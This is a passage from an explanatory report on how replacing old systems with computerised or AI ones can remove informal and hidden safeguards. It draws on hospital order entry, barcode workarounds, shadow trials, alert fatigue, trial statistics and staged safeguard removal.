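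Doctors also misread information on the screen. If the usual dose of a drug was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy stocked 10 mg tablets, the screen displayed 10 mg, and some doctors ordered that. Allergy warnings appeared only after the doctor had placed the order, and doctors said this encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacists. Pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%. A hospital that later automated the pharmacists' review might not know how much doctors relied on it.

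Koppel and colleagues measured risks rather than harm, and they did not compare the system with paper, which also led to many errors. Critics told American Medical News (2005) that the system dated from the late 1960s and that the hospital no longer used it. That is a fair objection to treating the 22 risks as typical, but a weaker objection to the method. The researchers had not expected the system to contribute to errors, and they think only open-ended interviews and observation could have revealed that it did.

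### Why nobody can say what caused the deaths in Pittsburgh

*Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) compared deaths before and after the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced a commercial ordering system over six days. Among children transferred from other hospitals, 39 of 1,394 died in the 13 months before (2.80%) and 36 of 548 in the five months after (6.57%). At the old rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the patients, the odds of death were 3.3 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6), so chance is unlikely to explain the increase.

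The ordering system was only one of the things that changed. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, list four others:

- Staff could no longer send orders until the child had arrived and the hospital had registered them.
- The hospital moved the dispensing of drugs from a satellite pharmacy to a central one.
- Doctors and nurses were further apart while doctors entered orders.
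- Staff across the hospital took on different roles to support the new system.

The first two could easily delay urgent drugs. Previously, a doctor could order them while the child was still on the way. That head start may have been a hidden safeguard, and a registration rule removed it without anyone deciding it was unnecessary. *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007), a commentary on the study, mentions the three-month gap between staff training and the launch as another possible cause.

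A before-and-after comparison can't separate causes that begin in the same week or rule out causes unrelated to the project. Five months don't cover every season, for example, and the transferred children may have been sicker in ways that the adjustment missed. Even if the project caused the deaths, they might have come from a temporary disruption while staff learned the system or from a permanent loss of the old practices. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients*, which found no change in deaths in an emergency department, repeats the argument that five months was too short for doctors to adapt.

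Seattle's children's hospital introduced the same system after consulting Pittsburgh's. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) compared the 13 months before the change with the 13 months after in Seattle's intensive care unit. Deaths fell from 4.22% to 3.46% of patients, a difference that could be due to chance. The study included only 284 transferred children, among whom deaths fell from 9.6% to 6.29%. If the two periods had similar numbers of these children, about 23 of them died in total. That is too few to rule out a modest rise in the death rate, but enough to make a doubling unlikely.

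Del Beccaro and colleagues explain that Seattle had kept a way to get drugs without using the computer in an emergency. It also prepared standard sets of orders to save time and encouraged doctors and nurses to talk face to face. Seattle's result fits the theory that lost practices caused the deaths in Pittsburgh but doesn't prove it. Elkin, Gardner and Geissbuhler report in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* that seven experts found the two studies "almost non-comparable" because of differences in design and implementation.

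Good results are just as hard to interpret. Stanford's children's hospital began using a system from the same supplier in 2007. Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* describes how the hospital could by then learn from several others. Its death rate was 20% lower over the next 18 months, but Friedman (2010) notes that other projects there may have contributed.

*Effect of electronic records on mortality* (Bogale, Derseh and colleagues, 2024) combined 42 studies and estimated that electronic records lowered the odds of death by about 6%. But an average across hospitals doesn't show which of its own practices a hospital should keep. Of the 54 studies it reviewed, 17 were before-and-after comparisons and only four were randomised trials. Two used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which wards switch at different times, so that in most months some wards use the old system and others the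 new one. This would account for seasonal effects in a case like Pittsburgh's. To separate the effects of the registration rule and the pharmacy move, the hospital would also have to introduce them at different times.

### Workarounds that logs can't show

In many hospitals, nurses scan the patient's wristband and the drug's label, and a computer checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are right. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) found 15 kinds of workaround among nurses using these scanners at five hospitals. It identified 31 kinds of cause, such as soaked wristbands, torn labels and failing batteries. Logs from four of the hospitals showed that nurses had overridden the check for 10.3% of doses.

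The logs did not show some of the worst workarounds. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on door frames, carts or their own belts and scanned those instead of the wristbands, which looks like a perfect check in the log. The researchers learned of this from observation, interviews, staff meetings and a hazard analysis. Only observation revealed that when a cart didn't fit through the door of a patient's room, nurses took the scanner in without it and couldn't see the alarm for a wrong patient. A model trained on these logs would treat both kinds of scan as evidence that a nurse had checked the patient.

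The workarounds have persisted as the scanners have spread. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a Norwegian study in which researchers watched 44 nurses give 884 doses and found departures from policy in more than half of the observations.

Departures from policy can add protection as well as remove it. To judge a workaround, the team can ask what would happen when the system is wrong. If the wrong patient is in the bed, a nurse who scans the door frame will still get a confirmation, so this workaround removes the check. At the control centre in Maastricht, where some desks had no paper strips, every controller kept a pad and wrote notes by hand. This workaround adds protection because the notes would survive a computer failure, and one controller said that writing helped her remember her decisions.

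Many workarounds have both a benefit and a fault. At the hospital with the 22 error risks, nurses recorded some drugs, especially insulin, on separate paper because the computer took so long, but colleagues sometimes missed these records. It is better to find out what such a workaround achieves and provide that another way than to ban it, which removes the benefit, or copy it into the new system, which preserves the fault. Seattle's emergency route for drugs is a good example, since staff would probably have invented a less reliable one without it.

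The team should also test its judgement against actual errors where it can. Koppel and colleagues reasoned about which errors each workaround could cause. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* describes a plan to measure whether errors are more common when nurses use workarounds.

### Whom to watch, when, and what to ask

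Managers are a poor source of information about informal work. Mackay's host in Maastricht said that controllers had moved from paper strips to electronic ones, but over two days the only person who used the electronic strips was a student taking a test. The host at Amsterdam's approach centre said that controllers never wrote on strips any more, but controllers had written on 80% of the roughly 50 used strips that the host handed over.

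Observers therefore need to spend time with the people who do the job, their trainees, and people in neighbouring jobs, such as the pharmacists who correct doctors' orders. Trainees are useful because experienced staff have to explain things to them. Mackay thought the French controllers could describe their own work so well because they were constantly teaching.

The choice of shifts to observe also matters. At night, Athis Mons ran on two desks, and the two controllers always sat next to each other, partly to make sure neither fell asleep. A daytime visitor would not have seen this. In heavy traffic, controllers wrote less but kept touching the strips, so a visitor who came only at busy times might have concluded that writing was unimportant. Handovers, breakdowns and maintenance days are also worth observing, because people then do by hand what the system normally does.

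Some protective work looks like idleness. Controllers with no assigned desk stood chatting near their colleagues while listening to them, and would break off mid-sentence to pick up a phone or help at a nearby desk. A visiting American pilot remarked on how relaxed they were. A new layout that moved them to a quieter room would look like an improvement, but they would no longer overhear when a colleague needed help.

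Seeing such things takes time. Mackay watched for six weeks before filming, and later showed clips to the controllers to check the researchers' understanding. Durso, Batsakes and colleagues, in *When and Why Do Controllers Mark Flight Progress Strips?*, used a more structured method that is easier to repeat after a change. Experts spent about 220 hours at five American centres and recorded which marks controllers made on the strips, then identified those that were both frequent and important.

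Observation will still miss most rare events. If an operator prevents an accident once in 1,000 hours, an observer who watches for 100 hours has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Interviews reach much further back. Fifteen people who have each worked 1,500 hours a year for ten years have 225,000 hours of experience between them. Their memories will contain mistakes, but the team can check the important ones against the logs. Useful questions include:

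- When did you last stop the system, or change what it was about to do?
- What made you suspicious, and where did you see, hear or smell it?
- Who would have noticed if you had been on a break?
- What do you do when the system is down?

Asking people about the last time they noticed a problem works better than asking what they usually do, because the second question tends to get the official procedure as an answer. Where they were when they noticed it can be the most valuable detail. If an operator noticed because a pump sounded different, moving the control room to another building will remove that safeguard.

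People won't answer honestly if they expect punishment. The review *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* includes a study in which nurses avoided having to report errors by redefining what counted as one. The team should promise not to use the answers for discipline and have someone other than the staff's managers ask the questions. In Relias Media's *Study*, Koppel advised hospitals to "go down on the floor" and find out why people use a system as they do.

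### Recording what the old system does with strange inputs

Observation covers what people do, but the old equipment may also behave in ways that nobody remembers. Engineers can find some of these behaviors by giving it rare inputs, on a spare unit or during a shutdown, and recording what it does. They might try a missing reading, a frozen one, two sensors that disagree, a command that arrives twice, or a power cut halfway through a cycle. They should also try every old setting and flag, including those that nobody uses, since a reused flag activated Knight Capital's forgotten code. They then give the new system the same inputs and try to explain each difference.

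A difference between the old and new systems doesn't show which is right. The old one may close a valve when a reading disappears because a designer intended it to, or only because the valve has a spring. Either way, the team now knows that the valve closes and can decide whether the new system should do the same. The test covers only the inputs someone thought of and the outputs someone measured.

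### How a clean shadow run can mislead

In *shadow operation*, the new system runs on live inputs while the old one keeps control. This is a good way to find out how a learned controller copes with ordinary conditions missing from its training data. *AI as an intervention* recommends it for medical AI, where it calls it a "silent trial", because it can measure a model's behaviour in new conditions without affecting patients. Practice varies, and according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues found no formal guidance for such trials in healthcare.

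During a trial, the old system can make the new one look safer than it is by filtering out bad inputs. In an invented example, a factory oven has a loose connector on its thermometer, and about twice a week the reading drops to 0 °C for a few minutes. An old input circuit ignores any sudden jump and holds the last good value until the signal returns. Engineers connect a learned controller downstream of this circuit and run it in shadow for 13 weeks. The connector fails about 26 times, but the controller never receives a false reading, so all its commands look sensible. In the new system, the controller will read the thermometer directly, and it may turn a hot oven up to full heat the first time the connector fails.

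The same thing can happen with actions. The oven has an interlock that cuts off the heater while the door is open. Suppose the learned controller commands heat with the door open 40 times during the 13-week trial. The heater stays off because the controller's commands aren't connected to it and the old interlock is still working. If the engineers look only at the oven's temperature, the trial seems perfect. But if the controller were connected, commands at that rate would place about 160 demands a year on the interlock.

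The team can connect the shadow system to the raw sensors and log each command it proposes before any filter or interlock acts on it. They can then count the commands each old protection would have blocked.

Even when a shadow system is well connected, its decisions don't affect the process. If its output would make the oven slightly too hot, the old controller still keeps the oven at the right temperature, so small errors can't build up as they would in real use. A shadow trial will also probably miss rare events. If a dangerous situation arises once in 20 years on average, a 13-week trial has about a 1% chance of including it.

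Shadow operation also cannot show how people's behaviour will change once they start using the system. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British trial in which researchers hid the AI's output from radiologists and other clinicians, partly to rule out automation bias. This protected the patients, but the trial therefore could not measure how much the radiologists would rely on the AI's output once they could see it.

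### Breaking things on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a fault to see what stops it from doing harm. With the oven empty and someone ready at the main switch, an engineer could unplug the thermometer, jam the fan or cut the controller's power. This tests the whole installation, including the wiring and the fallback, and can show that the protections act in an unexpected order. If the heater goes off before the listed cutout has acted, something else turned it off, and the team has probably found a hidden safeguard.

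When testing a learned model, unusual data can serve as the fault. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for stress tests, before live use, on images such as scans severely distorted by metal implants or scans of anatomy that the training data did not include.

Engineers can inject only the faults they have imagined, and they can't try many combinations, because even twenty faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Fault injection also doesn't measure how often a fault occurs in real life. Staff who know a test is coming will respond faster than they would to an unexpected fault at night, so some tests should be unannounced, provided the fault can't hurt anyone.

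### Removing one safeguard at a time in simulation

Some safeguards are too important to switch off on real equipment. In a simulation, engineers can disable each one in turn, run the same dangerous situations and count how often harm follows. The results depend heavily on how they model the remaining safeguards.

Suppose the oven's fan stops, which would start a fire if the heater stayed on. An airflow switch and a temperature cutout can each turn off the heater. The table gives the expected number of fires in 10,000 simulated fan failures, assuming that the two devices fail independently:

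| Disabled | If the devices always work | If each fails 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 |
| Airflow switch | 0 | 100 |
| Temperature cutout | 0 | 100 |
| Both | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the middle column, each device seems useless because the other one always works. A team that trusted this column might remove either device, and perhaps both in separate projects. The simulation should therefore include realistic failures, including common-cause failures, and the engineers should try removing safeguards in pairs.

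A simulation cannot show the effect of removing a safeguard that it leaves out. If the oven's operator turns off the heater on hearing the fan stop, and the simulation omits this, it will overstate the danger today and will not show the danger increasing when the operator moves to another room. This is a reason to do the interviews and observation before building the simulation.

### Studies of AI that watch only one side of the change

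People's behaviour after the switch to AI is the hardest thing to test in advance. The most direct method is to observe the same informal checks before and after the switch, but recent hospital studies tend to cover only one of these periods. *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation* examines a chatbot that a hospital with about 2,000 beds launched in December 2023. The researchers began collecting data in March 2024, so they did not directly observe the old way of working. A Swedish study plan, *Investigating the Implementation and Impact of AI-Assisted Fall Prevention in Hospitals*, schedules about 200 hours of staff observation at three, six and nine months after the AI goes into use, but none before.

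In *Anticipated Barriers and Facilitators to the Implementation of an AI Tool*, researchers observed how hospital staff keep the air free of infection before the introduction of an AI tool to advise them. Repeating those observations once the tool is in use could show which habits staff had kept.

*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* did compare a Shenzhen hospital ward before and after it introduced AI, but its design has the same weakness as the Pittsburgh study. The ward switched on six AI modules on 1 April 2025, covering tasks from patient safety monitoring to logistics, and the researchers compared 108 patients from the three months before with 108 from the three months after. The simultaneous launch, which the researchers regard as a clean break, meant that every later patient had the complete system, but it also makes it impossible to tell which module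 caused a change. The hospital had also installed wristbands and fall detectors in February, so some of the new equipment was already in place during part of the "before" period.

A hospital could run a better, inexpensive study. For two weeks before the launch, it could count how often nurses phone the pharmacy about an order, colleagues spot a mistake in passing, and someone stops a task to ask a question. It could repeat the counts after one, six and twelve months and compare them with counts from a ward that has not switched. A fall in phone calls could mean either that orders contain fewer errors or that nurses have stopped looking for them. Planting errors would help the hospital tell which.

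## When can an old safeguard be removed?

A careful search may leave a team with a long list of old safeguards, and keeping them all is not always right. Some have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, some interfere with better safeguards, and a few were designed for the wrong danger.

### What it costs to keep a safeguard

Every safeguard needs testing and repair. If one trips unnecessarily, it also stops production, and restarting can be hazardous. In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects plant operators to consider whether a safety measure could create new risks by activating when it shouldn't. A halt can also cause problems elsewhere, as when the 2015 trading pauses made fund prices harder to correct.

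The best measurements of these drawbacks come from hospital warnings. When a doctor orders two drugs that may interact, the ordering software shows an alert, usually generated by a fixed rule rather than machine learning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled the published figures and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of such alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

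A doctor may have a good reason to override an alert, such as already knowing about the interaction and planning to monitor the patient. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so the override rate alone isn't enough to decide which alerts to drop. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts its software produced for "very severe" interactions between 2019 and 2021. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases.

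There is little evidence that drug interaction alerts help patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight suitable studies, with 43,413 patients. The alerts changed what doctors prescribed. The odds of a harmful interaction were 14% lower with alerts, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 44% lower to 34% higher, so the alerts could be preventing many injuries or none.

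Bad warnings can also lead people to ignore good ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes clinicians who habitually dismiss warnings, as the Therac-25's operators came to do. Alerts can also malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one that went off by accident when an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, staff at one medical centre received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts. By those figures, about four of the original 48 alerts mattered and 12 remained. Keeping all four among those 12 is more important than reducing the total.

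Turning a warning into a hard limit doesn't always solve the problem. A randomised trial at two medical centres in Philadelphia tested this in 2006 and 2007, for orders that combined the blood thinner warfarin with a certain antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of the near-absolute blocks, compared with 14% of the ordinary warnings. But the trial ended early because the block delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

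Physical safeguards can also become unnecessary. *Combustible Gas Control in Containment* (NRC, 2003) dropped the US nuclear regulator's requirement for hydrogen recombiners, devices that combine hydrogen with oxygen inside a reactor's containment building before the gas can burn. The requirement had covered only accidents that the plants were designed to withstand, and NRC staff had concluded that only hydrogen from more severe accidents seriously threatened the building. The regulator also relaxed its requirements for gas monitoring but did not abolish them. These decisions followed about 20 years of research, which is a much better basis for removing a safeguard than a long period without accidents.

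### When the cost is high enough

Under British safety law, according to HSE, a company may leave out a protective measure because of its cost only if that cost is *grossly disproportionate* to the reduction in risk. The company may relax existing controls when circumstances change, but the risk must stay as low as is reasonably practicable. HSE won't accept a less protective option merely because it is much cheaper.

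HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. If the explosion is expected once in 100,000 years and the plant will run for 25 years, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283 at 2003 values. HSE multiplies this by a factor of at most about 10 to favour safety, so spending up to roughly £93,000 might be reasonable.

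Suppose the plant is that safe only because of a trip that fails on 1 demand in 100. Without the trip, the explosion would be likely once in 1,000 years. The trip is therefore worth 99 times £9,283, or about £920,000 over 25 years, before any factor in favour of safety. A second trip, added as a backup, could be worth no more than the original £9,283, or about £370 a year. If the second trip is expensive, it may well be a candidate for removal, provided that the first one stays.

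### How many demands a trial needs

Suppose a team wants to replace an old safeguard with a learned one that fails with probability p on each demand. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting through n demands without any is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a claim that the new safeguard fails no more than 1 time in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 demands without a failure. A single failure raises the number to about 47,000. (The figure of 4,600 demands for 1 in 1,000, used earlier, was for 99% confidence. At 95% it is 3,000.)

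If a safeguard is needed only twice a year, a one-year trial can't show that its substitute is reliable. The 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for two demands, but the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 78% on the probability of failure per demand if the substitute handles both. It could handle both even if it fails more often than it works. Collecting 30,000 natural demands would take 15,000 years at one site, or 150 years at 100 sites.

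A controller that has run for 8,760 hours and met two demands has been tested only twice, so hours of operation don't help show that it is reliable. The team can create demands artificially if the tests resemble real ones. It can also keep another independent safeguard in place, so that the substitute can be less reliable. If each fails 1 time in 100, harm would occur once in 5,000 years at two demands a year. Supporting the substitute's 1-in-100 failure rate takes about 300 demands, instead of the 30,000 needed if it had to provide the same protection alone.

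Common harms are easier to study. MASAI, the Swedish trial of reduced checking in breast screening, could compare rates of harm directly because it included over 100,000 women and the harm affects more than one in a thousand. Few industrial hazards cause harm that often.

### Why a high benchmark score doesn't settle it

A supplier may offer a benchmark score instead of such a trial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, shows how much an average score can leave out. The researchers gave 18 AI models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants.

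The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. All of them got at least one of four tries right in every group, so they could do the tasks, but not every time. A safeguard often gets one try, and nobody knows at that moment whether the answer is wrong, whereas someone using a chatbot can ask again after a strange answer.

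Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the 86% does not estimate how often a model would fail at work. By the 3/n rule, even a perfect score on all 544 questions would only support a failure rate below about 1 in 180, and only if the questions resemble the real demands. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text, which matters for any safeguard that has to recognise something in a camera image.

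Averages also count every case equally. If 100 of 10,000 factory camera images show a person in danger, a model that misses all 100 and gets everything else right scores 99%. The team needs to know the model's score on those 100 images, and preferably on several thousand more like them.

### Six questions, in order

In the list below, the questions about harm come before the question about cost, because nobody can tell whether a safeguard is too expensive without knowing how much harm it prevents.

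1. **How severe is the harm, and can anyone reverse it?** A spoiled batch allows a team to learn from mistakes, and a death doesn't.
2. **How often will the new controller need the safeguard?** The old demand rate may be far too low if the new system works closer to the limit.
3. **Which independent protections remain?** Count only those that survive the failure in question.
4. **What evidence supports the substitute?** Compare the number of realistic demands with the number that the claim requires.
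5. **What does keeping the old safeguard cost?** Include spurious trips, wasted attention and whatever the new system can't do because of it.
6. **How quickly could the site restore it?** A setting takes minutes, while a skill may take years.

A safeguard should stay if it prevents severe, irreversible harm that no remaining protection or tested substitute would prevent, regardless of how much it costs to keep or how easily it could be restored. Otherwise, a high cost and easy restoration both favour a trial removal.

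The table applies the sequence to a robot whose small motor limits its speed, the radiotherapy measurement made without a patient, and a drug alert. The robot is hypothetical, and its approach and miss rates come from the earlier factory example. The drug alert comes from the teaching hospital described above, where one pair of blood thinners, a tablet and an injection, caused 49.8% of the alerts.

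| | Robot's slow motor | Measuring the beam with no patient | Alert for two blood thinners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Crushing, often permanent | Wrong dose, often permanent | Serious bleeding |
| Demands | 5,000 approaches a year, 5 of them missed by the detector | Unknown for plans made by AI | Orders in which the drugs really overlap |
| What remains | Learned detector, emergency stop | Recalculation of the dose, physicist's review | Pharmacists' review |
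| Evidence for the substitute | Fewer than 1 miss in 1,000 | Caught 72% of failing cases, against 6% | A narrower rule, not yet tested |
| Cost of keeping | Slower work | Staff and machine time for every plan | About 19,000 alerts in three years |
| Restoring it | A day, but an injury is permanent | A day, if staff stay in practice | Minutes |
| Outcome | Keep | Reduce to a sample | Remove for orders that don't overlap |

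The factory keeps the slow motor because it makes the detector's five misses a year harmless. To rely on the detector alone, the factory might want no more than one miss in 20 years, or 1 in 100,000 approaches. Showing that the detector is this reliable would take 300,000 approaches without a miss, which is 60 years of ordinary work. Fewer approaches might be enough if most misses at the higher speed still hurt nobody, but the factory can't test this on its workers. It could fit fast motors to the robots that work behind a closed fence.

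Beam measurement is a human check that a department can cut back. In Kry's comparison, recalculating the dose with separate conventional software found far more bad plans than measurement did. However, those plans didn't come from the department's new AI planner, so the department should first run both checks on 300 of the planner's plans, which would take six weeks at ten plans a day. If measurement finds no errors that recalculation missed, up to 1% of plans could still contain such an error. The department could then measure one plan in ten, plus the first few after every model update or machine repair. These measurements would keep staff in practice and test the machine itself, which recalculation can't do.

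The hospital's study attributed the alert's false alarms partly to a time window that was too wide. The window could include patients who stopped one drug before starting the other. The hospital can remove the warning in those cases and keep it for patients who take both drugs at the same time.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that learned filters that hide the alerts each doctor tends to dismiss have proved feasible in single-site studies. But a filter trained on overrides also learns from the inappropriate ones, so it could hide an alert from the doctor who most needs it.

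### Removing a safeguard in stages

A safeguard should first be disabled in a way that staff can reverse, such as with a locked switch or a changed setting. If possible, it should keep detecting the conditions that would have triggered it. *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* describes how Steele and colleagues ran new prescribing rules in the background at outpatient clinics for 17 weeks, without showing doctors any messages, to record a baseline before switching the alerts on. A hospital that switches an alert off can use the same method to count how often it would have appeared and record what doctors did without it.

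Counting demands matters because injuries come too late and too rarely. Suppose a machine meets 20 demands a year, and two independent safeguards each fail 1 time in 100. The first stops nearly all the demands, so only one reaches the second every five years. After the team disables the first, all 20 reach the second:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Demands that reach the second safeguard | 0.2 a year | 20 a year |
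| Injuries | 0.002 a year | 0.2 a year |

The risk of injury has risen a hundredfold, but there is still an 82% chance that no one will be injured in the first year. A team that counts demands will see the change within weeks.

The team should also decide in advance what will make it restore the safeguard, because after removal there will always be a reason to wait another month. For example, a team that expects two demands a month under the new controller might set the trigger at six. If its estimate is right, the monthly count will reach six by chance about once in five years. If the true rate is six a month, the count has a 55% chance of reaching the trigger in the first month and an 80% chance of doing so within two. For severe harm, one unexplained demand might be enough. A gap in the records should also count as a trigger, because a count of zero can mean that the counter is broken.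 Someone on each shift needs the authority to restore the safeguard without waiting for a meeting.

The site must also be able to restore the old safeguard. It should keep the parts, drawings and software version, and should switch the safeguard back on at least once during the trial to check that it still works. If the safeguard is a human check, staff should continue it on a sample so that they keep the skill.

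Leaving disabled parts in place is risky, as Knight Capital's forgotten code showed. Staff may also think a disabled safeguard still works because they can see it. A clear label, a named owner and an end date reduce both problems. On that date, the team removes the safeguard completely, restores it, or writes down why it needs more time.

ONR accepts that risk may have to rise temporarily during essential work such as maintenance, provided that the operator monitors and controls it. Operators should apply at least the same discipline to a trial removal, starting at one site or on one production line and removing one safeguard at a time. For alerts, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers to track response times, reasons for overrides and later safety problems, and not to rely on a single override rate.

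### What weak monitoring leaves unknown

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in about three years before the change. From then until November 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least ten people were reportedly injured. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

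Most of the injury reports allege that the system misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. None of this is confirmed. The FDA warns that such reports can be incomplete, may describe the same incident, and can't establish a cause. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to any injury. Acclarent denies the claims in the stroke patients' two lawsuits.

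Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but they don't include the number of operations. The rate per operation hardly changed if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, but it rose more than fourfold if they used it only twice as often. Publicity and lawsuits can also make hospitals report more.

FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that certain software versions displayed the tip of a scraping instrument in the wrong position. The FDA listed the cause as "Software Design Change". The record doesn't mention AI, and TruDi's learned functions identify anatomy and plan a path, so the fault may have been in a conventional part of the software. There is also no evidence that Acclarent removed an older safeguard when it added AI.

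Better records could have settled much of this with little extra work. For each operation, the system could have logged the software version and whether the AI functions were on, which would have supplied the missing denominator, the number of operations done with and without AI. If hospitals had switched at different times, the maker could have compared the two versions over the same months. Surgeons could also have touched a bony landmark with the instrument at the start of each operation and recorded how far the displayed position was from the true one. That would have given a measurement from every patient, including the thousands who were not harmed.
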